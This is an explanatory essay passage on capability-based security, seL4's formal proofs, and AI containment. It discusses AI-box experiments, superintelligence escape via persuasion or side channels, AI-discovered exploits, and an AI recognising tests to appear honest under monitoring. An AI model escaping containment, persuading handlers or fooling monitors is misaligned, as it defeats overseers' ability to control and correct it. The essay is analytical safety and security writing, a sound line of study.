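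Miller and Shapiro claim this only for the channels that the system officially provides. A confined program that holds a secret might still signal it to another program by making the processor alternately busy and idle. Agoric's *A Taxonomy of Security Issues for understanding language-based security and modularity* says it is plausible that nobody can stop secrets from leaking through side channels such as the hardware flaws Meltdown and Spectre. The essay also says the word "security" is so broad that it causes confusion. Preventing a program from changing a file is a different problem from preventing it from revealing the file's contents, and capabilities are much better at the first.

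### Counting what could go wrong

An access matrix is a table with a row for each program and a column for each resource. A filled cell means the program can access the resource. Suppose a user has ten programs and 100 files. If every program has the user's full access, all 1,000 cells are filled. If each program gets only the two files it needs, 20 cells are filled.

But some cells matter more than others. Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro suggest imagining the matrix with each row's height proportional to the program's chance of being corrupted or confused, and each column's width proportional to the damage an attacker could do with that resource. The filled area then roughly measures risk. They don't draw the matrix this way because hardly anyone knows the probabilities or the amounts of damage.

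Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose 99 of the files are worth $10 each and one, a customer database, is worth $10,000. An attacker has a 10% chance each year of taking over the email program and a 1% chance for each of the other nine programs, and destroys everything the captured program can reach. Adding up chance times damage gives these expected losses:

| Arrangement | Filled cells | Expected loss per year |
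|---|---|---|
| Every program can reach every file | 1,000 | $2,088 |
| Two files each; the email program needs the database | 20 | $1,003 |
| Two files each; one of the safer programs needs the database | 20 | $104 |

The number of filled cells falls by 98% in both restricted arrangements, but the expected loss falls by 52% in one and 95% in the other. The case with the smaller reduction is realistic. Miller and colleagues consider the email program the worst they have found among programs ordinary people use, because it needs an address book, secret keys and a network connection at the same time.

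The simple count also leaves out indirect access. A program without permission to read a file can still learn its contents if another program sends it a copy. Miller and Shapiro therefore distinguish permission, which covers what a program can do directly, from authority, which includes what it can bring about through other programs. A matrix that records only permissions may make a system look much safer than it is.

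A program also has to hand out the files, and it needs access to all of them. Including it adds an eleventh row with 100 filled cells, so the restricted system has 120 filled cells rather than 20. This program can be small, and people can check it more carefully than they could check ten large ones. But a flaw in it would remove every other limit at once, much as one way of reading the disk would expose all seven of Amber's hidden keys.

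### Limits inside limits

Miller and colleagues want to apply least authority at four scales: the people in an organisation, the programs each person runs, the modules in each program, and the objects in each module. An employee might have access to her own department's files, her email program to her mail and address book, and the program's encryption module only to the keys. An attacker who takes over the encryption module then gets a small part of what the employee can reach, which is itself a small part of what the organisation owns.

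Miller, Peterson and Duettmann's book illustrates the effect with a shape called the Menger sponge. Each face begins as a solid square. Removing the middle ninth leaves eight smaller squares, and removing the middle ninth of each of those leaves 64. If the solid area stands for risk, the fraction remaining after n rounds is (8/9)^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

The fraction shrinks slowly, however. Four rounds, one for each of the scales above, leave 62% of the original area, and it takes 20 rounds to get below 10%. Real systems might do much better at each scale. If each of the four removed 90% of the risk, one part in 10,000 would remain. The book says that its pictures are not to scale and that nobody knows how to measure these quantities, so it supports the claim that the reductions multiply but doesn't show how large they are.

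The process cannot continue inside older software. A capability system can put Microsoft Excel in a box with access to a single spreadsheet, but inside the box every part of Excel has the same access as the whole program. Miller and colleagues remark that nothing would prevent Excel's square root function from overwriting the spreadsheet. Further rounds therefore cannot reduce the risk inside such boxes. If the first round removes one ninth of the risk and a quarter of what remains lies inside old programs, the total cannot fall below 22% of the original risk.

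### CapDesk and the hostile browser part

CapDesk applied these ideas to a graphical desktop. In his 2006 doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition*, Miller credits Stiegler as CapDesk's creator and main developer. Stiegler used E, a language that the company Electric Communities had created for an online virtual world.

To edit a letter under CapDesk, the user double-clicks it as usual. CapDesk treats the double click as permission, opens the letter and gives the editor a capability to that one file. The user answers no security questions, and the editor can't reach other files in the same folder. If a program needs lasting access to something, such as a mail server, it requests that access during installation. A component called the powerbox handles these requests and any later ones. The powerbox's code was short enough for people to check closely, and the much larger applications around it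 had too little authority to do serious damage.

CapDesk could confine only programs written for it, so researchers at HP Labs built a companion called Polaris for existing Windows XP software. Polaris ran each program under a separate user account with almost no access. When the user opened a file, Polaris copied it to a folder the account could reach. Miller and colleagues report that regular Polaris users left macros switched on. Macros are small programs inside documents, and they were then a common way to spread viruses.

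The hardest case was the DarpaBrowser, a web browser that ran under CapDesk. A browser's renderer turns a web page's code into the words and pictures on the screen. It has to process whatever strangers put on their websites, so it is an obvious target for attackers. The DarpaBrowser's designers assumed the renderer was already hostile and tried to build the rest of the browser so that this wouldn't matter.

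They tested the design by writing a malicious renderer that tried to escape from the browser and reach the user's data. According to Koppmann, it failed. They then ran the same renderer in a version of the browser without confinement, and it reached valuable data. This shows that the attack worked and that confinement had stopped it in the first run. But the people who built the defence also wrote the attack, so the test covered only what they had thought of, which Yudkowsky would call ordinary paranoia.

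David Wagner, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Dean Tribble wrote a separate analysis of the browser's architecture, dated 4 March 2002. Their review was only partly independent, because Tribble was also one of Miller's co-authors. Three years later, Miller and colleagues cited it as a review of the browser's security properties and still called the browser a proof of concept rather than something practical. Wagner evidently thought the approach had promise, since he later helped design Joe-E, with early advice from Miller and Stiegler.

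Much of the project's remaining work went into what its members called taming. E ran on top of Java, whose standard libraries let any program open a file by giving its name. A renderer that could call that part of the library would have escaped its restrictions at once, so the team had to go through the libraries and close off such routes. Because a single missed route would have been enough for an escape, the designers of a capability system have to find every hole in the software they build on, even though they don't have to foresee every attack.

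Google reached a similar design for ordinary users a few years later. *Browser Security* (Reis, Barth and Pizano, 2009) explains that Chrome runs its rendering engine in a Windows process that can't open the user's files or devices. An attacker who takes over the engine still has to find a way out of that process. Chrome limits a whole process, whereas E could limit each object separately.

### Why most computers still don't work this way

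Peterson and colleagues call today's software "insecurable", meaning that no amount of repair will make it safe, because it rests on the wrong rules about access. They think most of the techniques for building better software date from the 1960s and 1970s. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, for example, described capabilities in 1966. If Peterson and colleagues are right, the problem is mainly that people don't adopt these techniques.

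Part of the reason is the effort required. Mettler and colleagues think the greatest challenge in using Joe-E is that most programmers are unlikely to know the principles for dividing up authority, and will probably need training. They didn't try to convert existing Java programs, since most would break Joe-E's rules and few have a suitable structure. They did convert a library for reading web pages that had more than 10,000 lines, but a modern operating system has tens of millions of lines. Running parts of a program in separate compartments also slows it down and makes it harder to write. *Cheri Building a Foundation for Secure Trusted Computing Bases* (2016) observes that developers therefore use compartments mainly where they fit easily or where a break-in would be worst, as in browsers.

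Peterson and colleagues think the market makes this worse. A small company can follow ordinary practice and rely on attackers to prefer bigger targets. By the time it is big enough to attract them, it can afford to manage the damage without fixing the cause. The researchers also expect that even a terrible breach wouldn't help, because frightened managers would spend more on familiar methods and avoid anything that looks experimental.

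They hope for the gradual replacement that Duettmann expected, which they call genetic takeover. Personal computers first worked alongside mainframes and then replaced most of them. Cities prepare for earthquakes in a similar way by requiring owners to strengthen old buildings when they renovate. The 2017 paper listed six projects that might start such a takeover in software, but acknowledged that none had been widely adopted.

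CHERI builds capabilities into the processor, so the hardware checks each program's references to memory. The chip designer Arm has put it into experimental processors, but ordinary phones and laptops don't have it. Capsicum is part of FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. A program that switches on Capsicum's capability mode can no longer open files by name and can never switch the mode off, but developers have to adapt each program to use it.

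Hardened JavaScript, which Agoric develops and the 2017 paper calls Secure EcmaScript, makes the web's main programming language follow object-capability rules while still running much existing code. Browsers don't apply it to ordinary web pages. *Realms and Evaluator Shim Security* (Warner, 2019) reports two security bugs found within four days in a library that Hardened JavaScript was built on. The developers released a fix nine days after the second report. They then decided, as Coral would have advised, to replace the library with a simpler one that gives attackers less to exploit.

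Some of CapDesk's ideas have spread under other names. *awesome ocap*, an online list of capability projects, compares the powerbox to the file chooser that many Linux desktops provide for sandboxed applications. The user picks a file in a window that the application doesn't control, and the application gets that file. So capability security has started to take over in places where somebody could add a limit without rebuilding the underlying system. The seL4 operating-system kernel, which has a mathematical proof of correctness, is a more thorough attempt to limit what programs can do.

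### The 2017 forecast

Peterson and colleagues also predicted what would finally force a change. Governments at the time were stockpiling flaws that their experts had discovered. Peterson and colleagues imagined attack software that would examine a target while connected to it, find a flaw nobody knew about, and exploit it immediately. They predicted that entrenched systems would not survive such software, which they considered "likely to precede AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that outperforms people at all intellectual work).

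The book later claimed that this threshold had already been crossed, because the winner of a hacking contest for machines had found and exploited unknown flaws without human help. That was premature for ordinary software, but the claim looks much more plausible in 2026. In *Journey to Root, Episode I* (2026), the security firm Calif describes using Gemini, Claude and other tools to break into Chrome through a chain of five flaws. The work took three months, part-time, and people directed it, so this wasn't the self-sufficient attacker of the forecast. Chrome's compartments made the attack harder, because after taking over the part that runs a web page's code, the team needed more flaws to reach the process that handles graphics. AI makes that extra work easier.

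The attack also took much longer than the one in the forecast, which would find a flaw and exploit it during a single connection. Calif found its first bug in March 2026, started on the chain in April and had a reliable exploit by the first week of June. If Chrome's developers had learned of one of the flaws during that time, they could have fixed it and broken the chain. They would not have time to do this against software that worked within minutes.

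One break-in is not enough to show whether entrenched systems will survive. Peterson and colleagues feared that a large part of the world's software would be destroyed, whereas Calif broke into one program and published its method.

The 2017 paper predicted that attacks on that scale would do some good by giving even new companies a reason to pay for secure foundations. If an attack costs almost nothing, the attacker doesn't have to choose between a large company and a small one, so being harder to attack than others no longer protects a company. But the same attacks might destroy so much existing software that moving to secure foundations would become harder, and might seriously damage the world economy.

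The order of events was also meant to matter. Peterson and colleagues pictured purpose-built attack tools that combined machine learning with programs that analyse code, and these could have arrived long before general AI. The tools Calif named are general-purpose models that can also write essays and do mathematics. They may make it cheaper to rewrite old software, which the 2017 paper didn't consider. But anyone who waits for attacks before starting to rebuild may have much less time than Foresight expected, because each improvement in these models' ability to attack is also a step towards general AI.

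## The sealed computer: whether a proof can hold against a smarter attacker

If AI that can break ordinary software is also a step towards general AI, secure foundations will have to withstand attackers much cleverer than the people who built them. In 2017, Peterson and colleagues wrote that, to the degree that a system is formally secure, its security is "independent of the intelligence of the attacker". A system is formally secure when someone has proved mathematically that it has certain properties, usually with a computer checking every step. The researchers believed people could build such systems before general AI arrived, and that the systems would stay secure afterwards.

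Yudkowsky disagreed. On LessWrong's page, he adapted a remark of Schneier's to distinguish between security that keeps your little brother out of your files, security that keeps out major governments, and security that prevents a superintelligence from getting what it wants. He called the last kind unobtainable and added that anyone who somehow had it would find it very hard to know they did.

The two positions overlap. Coral, Yudkowsky's security professional, said that a brilliant attacker does no better than a stupid one against a program with no bad states, and Foresight makes much the same claim. A proof can cover every possible input, including those nobody tested, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing inputs cleverly. The positions differ on how much of a real system, including its chips, cables and staff, a proof can cover.

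### What the seL4 proof covers

Peterson and colleagues' best example was seL4, a microkernel. The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges and controls what every other program can access. A microkernel keeps this privileged part as small as possible and leaves other jobs, such as managing files, to ordinary programs. seL4 uses capabilities to control access, and its verified code is only about 10,000 lines long.

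Its developers began with a specification, a description in formal logic of what the kernel should do in response to each request. In 2009 they finished proving that the kernel's C code does what the specification describes and nothing more. For example, if a program sends the kernel text that is too long, the text cannot spill into neighbouring memory, because the specification contains no such behaviour. On some processors, a further proof shows that the binary instructions the processor runs match the C code, so nobody has to trust the software that translates one into the other.

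The security proofs depend on this proof. They show that a program running on seL4 can't change data without authorisation (integrity), interfere with another program's access to resources (availability), or learn another program's information without authorisation (confidentiality). These properties depend on how developers set the system up. For example, if they give two programs write access to each other's memory, seL4 will let each program overwrite the other's memory.

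seL4's developers report that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a defect of functional correctness in the verified code. Over the same period, people found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. Both kinds of code come from the same project, which makes this a fairer comparison than one with another operating system.

*AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote a working attack for each, at roughly $1,280 per flaw. Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. If the figure is 30 million, the model found about one flaw per 32,000 lines, and at that rate a kernel of 10,000 lines would contain about a third of a flaw. Nobody seems to have published a comparable AI search of seL4, but if one found no flaws, seL4's small size might explain that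 as much as its proof does.

A smaller case from April 2026 fits the pattern in seL4's record. Bowne and Spindler (2026), in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, describe lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had proved correct. A tester used Claude to run it on unusual inputs and found two bugs after 105 million runs. Both were in code the proof did not cover.

### What the proof assumes

Heiser, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, calls the seL4 kernel bug-free in a strong sense, "subject to assumptions" (Heiser 2026). seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions. On Arm processors, the proof assumes that about 340 lines of assembly code, which control the hardware directly, are correct. It also leaves out about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. It assumes that the hardware behaves as the formal model predicts and that nobody has tampered with it.

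The proof also assumes that no faulty or malicious device overwrites the kernel. Some devices, including many network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, so developers have to leave them out or verify the software that operates them.

The developers would rather trust this short list than many thousands of lines of code. They review the unproved parts by hand, but review can miss flaws. seL4's release notes from July 2026 list a fix for a flaw in every earlier version for 32-bit Arm processors, including verified ones. A processor keeps copies of recently used data in a fast memory called a cache, and programs can request that the kernel tidy it. The kernel didn't check whether the memory was still in use at the given address, and if it wasn't, the whole system crashed. The proof didn't catch this because it assumes that cache operations work.

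The developers rated the flaw critical, although exploiting it required a program with the authority to map and unmap memory. The two standard toolkits for building systems on seL4 don't give their components that authority, so least authority protected many systems from a flaw that the proof didn't prevent.

A worse flaw in the same release let a malicious virtual machine, with help from the program managing it, run arbitrary code inside the kernel. The flaw affected only an unverified version for Intel-type processors. People found some of the other problems when they tried to extend the proofs and couldn't.

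The proofs now cover more than they did in 2017. In June, Proofcraft (2026), a company that works on the proofs, finished a correctness proof for a version of seL4 meant for cars and similar machines, where vital and less important functions share a computer. In August it completed the proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors.

Peterson and colleagues thought it likely that the US National Security Agency had ordered chip manufacturers to build secret trap doors into their chips, and acknowledged that no proof about software could defend against this. They suggested putting an open processor design on reprogrammable chips and laying out the circuits differently at random on each one, so that nobody could successfully tamper with most of them in advance. They expected this to reduce performance by at least a factor of ten. They also estimated that a 3% reduction is enough to make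 widespread adoption of a security measure very unlikely.

### The helicopter test

The US defence research agency DARPA tested seL4 in a programme called HACMS. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter they could all work on. Boeing's engineers then applied the methods to an unmanned helicopter, the Little Bird. A red team of professional hackers tried to break into both.

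At the start, the red team easily took over the helicopter's flight-control computer. After the engineers rebuilt the software, DARPA gave the red team six weeks to try again, and every attempt failed. DARPA then let the red team start inside a compartment that ran the helicopter's camera, but they couldn't get out of it. In August 2021, hackers at the DEF CON conference also failed to take over the quadcopter, according to *seL4 defeats DEF CON hackers*, a post on the seL4 project's forum.

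The test was demanding because the attackers started inside the system, as they had with CapDesk's browser, and this time they hadn't built the defence themselves. But six weeks of work by human experts is weak evidence of how the system would fare against a far cleverer attacker. The case for its security against such an attacker rests entirely on the proof and its assumptions.

The autopilot software also had a limit that attempts to hack it would not reveal. It accepted only authenticated commands in the correct format, but *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that this guarantee protects only against malformed messages. If someone entitled to give orders sends a harmful command in that format, the software will accept it.

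### A password in a fortress

LessWrong's page describes a machine whose secret is easy to steal even though its security proof is correct. A builder writes a program that performs a dangerous action when it receives the right password. He proves that it can't perform the action without the password, and that it can only reply "Yep" or "Nope". He examines the chip's transistors under a microscope to check that they match the design.

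The builder then puts the machine inside a fortress, in a room that takes twelve keys to open. The machine has its own generator, and explosives will destroy it if anybody comes through the walls. One network cable connects it to the outside. Only one person knows the 20-character password, and that person has bodyguards day and night.

A cryptographer tells him that an attacker could probably get the password through the cable. The program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess that begins correctly takes very slightly longer to reject. The attacker tries every possible first character, keeps the one with the slowest "Nope", and moves on to the second.

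If the password has 20 lower-case letters, there are 26^20 possibilities, or about 2 × 10^28. An attacker who can test each letter separately needs at most 26 tries per letter, or 520 in total.

Random network delays will hide such a small difference in any single reply, so the attacker has to repeat each try and average the times. Averaging n measurements reduces the random error by a factor of √n, so reducing it a thousandfold takes a million times as many tries.

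| Method | Tries | Time at 1,000 tries a second |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the whole password | 2 × 10^28 | 6 × 10^17 years |
| Guess letter by letter, with no random delays | 520 | About half a second |
| Guess letter by letter, repeating each try a million times | 520 million | 6 days |

The proof covered the content of the replies but not their timing. The cryptographer compares the fortress to a gate a hundred metres high in the middle of a desert, which an attacker will walk around. The builder was so sure of his fortress that he also left out some ordinary precautions. If he had allowed only one guess a second, the attack would have taken more than 16 years instead of six days. If he had made every rejection take the same time, the attacker would have learned nothing from the delays.

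People have carried out attacks like this on real systems. Some old Unix computers hashed the password, which was slow, only if the user name existed, so an attacker could tell from a slow refusal that the name was real. In 2003, researchers showed that a more complicated timing attack worked against secure web servers.

seL4 has the same gap. Its confidentiality proof covers information that passes through the kernel's own storage, but not information that one program can pick up from another through timing. Programs that share a processor also share its cache, so one program's activity can change how quickly another gets its data. Rob Sison of UNSW Sydney was due to report on this problem in September 2026, and seL4's summit programme describes the work of proving protection against timing channels as still under way.

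The proof of integrity doesn't need the assumption about timing, but the fortress shows how a leak can lead to a loss of control. The builder proved that the program performs the dangerous action when given the password, so an attacker who learns the password can trigger that action.

### Proof and expert review

Hashing the stored password would have made the attack harder, but nobody has proved that any hash function is hard to reverse. Cryptographers publish a design and invite others to attack it, and people begin to rely on it if skilled attackers fail for several years. This kind of assurance does depend on the attacker's intelligence, because we know only that the people who have tried so far have failed.

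HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Then Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

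Each bit of a key's strength doubles the work needed to break it, so halving the strength cuts that work by far more than half. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide the attacker's work by 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. Nobody lost anything in this case, because HAWK wasn't in use yet.

HAWK is evidence against treating long expert review as a substitute for proof, but not against Foresight's claim about proofs, since nobody had proved that forging HAWK's signatures was hard. The assembly and start-up code that the seL4 proof leaves out are in much the same position as HAWK was, because careful people have read them and believe they are right. Many systems that people describe as mathematically secure are also in this position. Their proofs show only that breaking the system would require solving some problem, and the belief that the problem is hard rests on experience.

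Peterson and colleagues mixed these two kinds of assurance. They expected an ecosystem secure against general AI to grow partly from seL4's proofs and partly from the constant attacks on programs that handle digital money. Surviving such attacks is useful evidence, but only of security against the attackers of the day.

Some people who build on seL4 have a more modest aim. Martin Dehnel-Wild, chief scientist of the company Kry10, argues in the 2026 summit programme that security is about making an attack so expensive that adversaries go elsewhere. That may be enough against criminals with many targets, but it is less reassuring when the attacker wants something that only one machine can provide.

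### The person who reads the answers

Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligence on secure, isolated hardware, able to communicate only by text, might still persuade its handlers to release it. Peterson and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but wrote that "this degree of human gullibility does not seem plausible to us". They suggested that experiments before general AI arrives might help settle the question.

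In 2002 Yudkowsky began what he called AI-box experiments, in which he played an imprisoned AI in a text conversation with somebody who was sure they would never let it out. The other person, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours but could win just by refusing to let the AI out. Yudkowsky won the first two games. *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) recounts three more, against people who had offered stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first of these and lost the other two. He kept the conversations secret.

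Five games with volunteers can't establish how often a real gatekeeper would give in. The players knew that no actual AI would escape, and without transcripts nobody can tell what persuaded those who gave in. The games do show that people's certainty that they would resist is a poor guide to whether they will, since the successful persuader was only human. Yudkowsky complains more broadly that people imagine the AI giving up at its locked door because they would rather stop thinking about the problem there, whereas he made himself keep looking for a way out.

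Later research comes closer to what Foresight asked for. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. It also found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Many people are already willing to give to charity, while a gatekeeper has instructions to refuse, so the study doesn't measure how likely a gatekeeper is to release an AI. But Foresight's doubt rested on an impression of how gullible people are, and AI well short of superintelligence has already outperformed professional persuaders.

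A gatekeeper also has to succeed every time. If each conversation independently has a 1% chance of ending in the AI's release, the chance of a release within 100 conversations is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. After 500 conversations, it is over 99%. A laboratory with a useful AI would hold far more than 500 conversations with it.

Secure architecture can solve part of this problem. The person who talks to the AI doesn't need the power to release it. A laboratory could require unanimous agreement from several other people who never read the AI's messages. The AI would then have to persuade its reader to persuade them, which is harder, though they may not look closely at the reasons given by a colleague they trust.

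The laboratory could also restrict what the AI can write. Yudkowsky suggested that the design that might come closest to being secure is a machine that only answers whether a mathematical statement can be proved. It could send out only 20 bits, at fixed times, with some outside check on the answer. Twenty bits allow about a million different messages but hold fewer than three characters of ordinary text, which leaves little room for persuasion. He was still uneasy, because researchers had shown that a program could make a computer's memory transmit on mobile-phone frequencies just by using it in a certain pattern. A metal cage would stop that signal, but he expected there might be another route nobody had thought of.

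Such a machine could help mathematicians, but it couldn't advise a doctor or run a company. Most of the value of an advanced AI comes from people acting on what it tells them, and every answer they act on gives the AI some influence over the world. seL4 can ensure that an AI's advice reaches only the intended doctor, but not that the advice is good, just as the helicopter's autopilot couldn't recognise a harmful command that was correctly formatted.

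### How much a cleverer attacker gains

An example with invented numbers shows what each side got right. Suppose a system's security rests on a proof and ten assumptions, and each assumption has an independent 1% chance of being false in a way that an attacker could exploit. Suppose also that human attackers would discover one in twenty of these flaws. Their chance of breaking in is then about 0.5%. An attacker clever enough to discover every flaw has a chance of just under 10%. More intelligence than that doesn't help, because in the remaining cases the system has no exploitable flaws.

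Foresight was right that such a ceiling can exist. A superintelligence can't make verified code depart from its specification by sending it an unusually clever request. This holds whether or not the attackers or defenders know how intelligent the attacker is. Hardware limits can work the same way. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* claims that capability-checking processors reduce the effect of a flaw that a language model found in FreeBSD. The alliance promotes the technology, but if its analysis is correct, the protection works equally well whoever finds the flaw.

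Yudkowsky was right that people can't be sure how high the ceiling is. The builder of the fortress could have listed ten assumptions and worked hard on all of them, yet missed the time the program takes to return "Nope", because the list includes only what somebody thought of. A much cleverer attacker is more likely to find the eleventh assumption, and the defenders have no way to calculate its probability.

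"Unobtainable" is still too sweeping. The word is reasonable for any attempt to imprison a superintelligence that regularly talks to people, but much less convincing for a small, verified component with one narrow job, such as preventing one program from overwriting another. The defenders of such a component know most of the assumptions they rely on and can keep reducing them, as seL4's developers have done since 2009.

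Foresight mainly wanted to use the sealed computer to protect the machines that everyone else depends on, rather than to confine an AI. Peterson and colleagues expected the knowledge of how to build general AI to spread quickly, so even if the first one stayed in an impenetrable box, other people would build and release their own. An electricity company could run its power grid on verified software without ever talking to the AI trying to break in, although its employees might still be tricked by a malicious email.

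Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should plan to face a hostile superintelligence, and that the first line of defence should be an AI that doesn't want to do harm. He had held a version of this view since at least 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI*, he rejected what he called the adversarial attitude, in which designers think of the AI as an opponent whose wishes they have to suppress. He wanted designers and AI to share aims, so that the AI would want its safeguards to work. The Omni Test applies the same idea.

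That conclusion depends not only on boxes being weak but also on someone being able to build an AI with harmless aims and know that they have done so. Peterson and colleagues doubted this because it seemed to them to require settling questions about what people really want, which philosophers have disputed for thousands of years. If they are right, the argument that the AI's goals are safe has gaps at least as large as those in the argument that the computer is secure, and there is no equivalent of the seL4 proof to show where they are.

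Each defence is worth having even if both are imperfect. If an AI has a 10% chance of wanting to do harm, and a harmful one would have a 50% chance of escaping, the overall chance of a harmful escape is 5%. Yudkowsky accepted containment on this basis. However, the 50% must be the chance that a hostile AI could escape. The owners would learn very little about that chance from years of quiet operation, because an AI with no wish to escape would stay in even a badly built box.

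## Foresight's proposal for many AIs that check one another

A third possible defence, besides giving an AI harmless goals and securing the computers it might attack, is to have other AIs restrain it. Foresight's proposal would extend secure architecture from the programs on one computer to a whole society of people and AIs.

The idea is about as old as Foresight. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler observed that institutions already control other institutions, as a court does when it overrules a ministry. Peterson and colleagues quote his remark that such examples "suggest that AI systems can control AI systems".

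### Programs that trade

In 1988, Miller and Drexler published papers on agoric systems, which they named after the Greek word for a marketplace. In these systems, programs belonging to different people buy and sell processor time, storage and services. A program that sorts lists might charge a small fee for each list and pay for the processor time it uses. If it worked badly, its customers would switch to other programs and it would run out of money. Object capabilities protect such a market by preventing programs from taking what they haven't paid for.

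The papers also offered a way to think about intelligence. Miller and Drexler imagined putting something in a box, passing problems in through a window, and offering rewards for solutions. Algae and fish would solve a few problems, such as turning light into chemical energy, and mostly ignore the rewards. A person would solve many more, and an industrial civilisation that included the algae, the fish and the researchers of Bell Labs would solve vastly more than a person.

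### From civilisation to many AIs

Peterson and colleagues built a political argument on this thought experiment in 2017, and Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, repeats it for general readers. By the box test, civilisation is already a superintelligence. It includes both people and machines, and it should remain more capable than any of its parts even as machines do a growing share of the thinking. Peterson and colleagues admit that civilisation doesn't meet some definitions of superintelligence, because it works at human speed on tasks that can't be divided. That could matter a great deal in an emergency, since an AI might attack before a parliament could meet.

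The next step in the argument is that civilisation already serves people, though imperfectly and without anyone having given it a goal. Duettmann argued that most of it consists of dealings people are free to refuse, which tend to leave them better off. Peterson and colleagues compare this tendency to a tropism, such as a plant's growth towards light.

For this to continue, people need something to offer in exchange. The book points out that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by specialising and trading. But if an AI is 100 times as fast as a person at that person's best job, an hour of human work is worth at most 36 seconds of the AI's time, which may not pay for food. Peterson and colleagues expected general AI to make human skills nearly worthless, so they proposed giving people capital. On what Drexler called Inheritance Day, everyone alive would receive an equal share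 of the unclaimed resources of space. Trustees would hold most of each share and release it gradually, because nobody has experience managing such property.

A singleton would end this arrangement, because it could ignore refusals. Everyone would then depend on its goals, and Foresight doubts that anybody can specify good ones. Peterson and colleagues call even the best outcome a benevolent dictatorship. They argue that political philosophers spent centuries asking who should rule before asking whether there had to be a single ruler, and that people who search for the right goal for a singleton are repeating that mistake.

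The book adds that the danger could begin before the singleton exists. A nuclear power that believes a rival is about to take over the world with AI has a reason to attack first, even if no such AI is possible.

Foresight concludes that there should be many AIs, working for different people and limiting one another. Because each would be a small part of the world, it would gain more from trading under common rules than from fighting everybody else. The book acknowledges that an AI may have little reason to keep the rules if it becomes nearly as large as the rest of the world.

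This is awkward for Peterson and colleagues, because they agreed with Bostrom that one AI would probably pull ahead suddenly. They reply that anyone able to give the first general AI the right goal should also be able to stop it from taking over, and could release the technology to many people at once. But that works only if the AI's makers can control it, which is the problem Yudkowsky was trying to solve. The makers would also have to give up an enormous advantage.

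Self-interest might restrain even an AI that is far ahead. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that a greedy superintelligence "refrains from full predation under surprisingly weak conditions". The paper draws on old arguments about rulers. For example, a ruler who takes a share of everything loses by ruining the country, and one who wants to borrow has to keep some promises. However, an AI could refrain from full predation and still take a lot, like a king who takes half of every harvest.

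### The American Constitution

Foresight's favourite precedent is the US Constitution. Its framers had to design an institution far more powerful than any individual and staff it with people who might abuse its power. James Madison, one of the framers, wrote that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary".

The US Constitution gives each official limited powers, which Foresight's book compares to least authority, and sets the branches of government against one another instead of specifying a perfect set of goals for the government. This makes government slow, but Foresight considers that acceptable. The main aim was to avoid tyranny, and Peterson and colleagues want AI developers to be similarly modest and concentrate on avoiding the worst outcomes. They judge that the Constitution kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years and much of it since.

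They concede that the Constitution's framers could draw on long experience of human nature and politics, while nobody has comparable experience of advanced AI. They don't discuss slavery, which the Constitution left in place for more than 70 years. The branches of government checked one another during that time, but this did little for people whom none of them represented.

### Six ways to control a delegated task

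Limiting what an agent can do is only one of the methods Foresight recommends. Economists call someone who asks for a task to be done the principal, and whoever does it the agent. Miller and Tulloh listed six techniques by which a principal can make an agent more likely to do what the principal wants, and Peterson and colleagues use the list for people, programs and AIs alike. The techniques might apply as follows to an AI that pays a company's bills:

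| Technique | Name in software or economics | Use with the bill-paying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Select the agent | Admission control | Choose a system with a good record of paying bills |
| Inspect its internals | Static analysis | Examine how it works before giving it any money |
| Allow certain actions | Least authority | Let it pay approved suppliers from one account, up to a limit |
| Explain the request | Abstraction design | Define a valid invoice and say when to ask a person |
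| Reward cooperation | Incentives | Make the AI's provider repay any money it wastes |
| Monitor the effects | Reputation feedback | Compare payments with goods received, and use the results when choosing the next system |

Suppose the AI takes a secret commission from an approved supplier that overcharges by 20%. Every payment stays within the spending limit and goes to a permitted account, so least authority doesn't prevent the fraud. Comparing prices might expose it, and making the provider repay the overcharge would remove much of the incentive for the fraud.

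Foresight expects the techniques to make up for one another's weaknesses, so that parts that are each easy to break can form a strong system. But checks can fail together, like Amber's seven hidden keys. For example, an AI that recognises when it is being tested could look honest during selection, inspection and monitoring.

Peterson and colleagues also claim that the combined approach works regardless of how intelligent the agent is. This is plausible for least authority, if the software enforcing it is sound, but much less plausible for the other techniques, since a more intelligent agent is harder to inspect, better at hiding the effects of its actions, and more likely to find a loophole in its instructions.

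### The view in 2025 and 2026

Foresight's 2026 call for grant proposals shows that it still holds this position. In a talk summarised by the Foresight Institute, Miller contrasts Madison's answer to the alignment problem with the expectation that a single AI will take over, and recommends object capabilities for interactions among AIs. The notes to his podcast interview, Foresight Institute's *Paperclips and Pyramids*, add that distributing power isn't enough, and that institutions also need a structure, like the separation of powers, that keeps any one of them from escaping the others' control.

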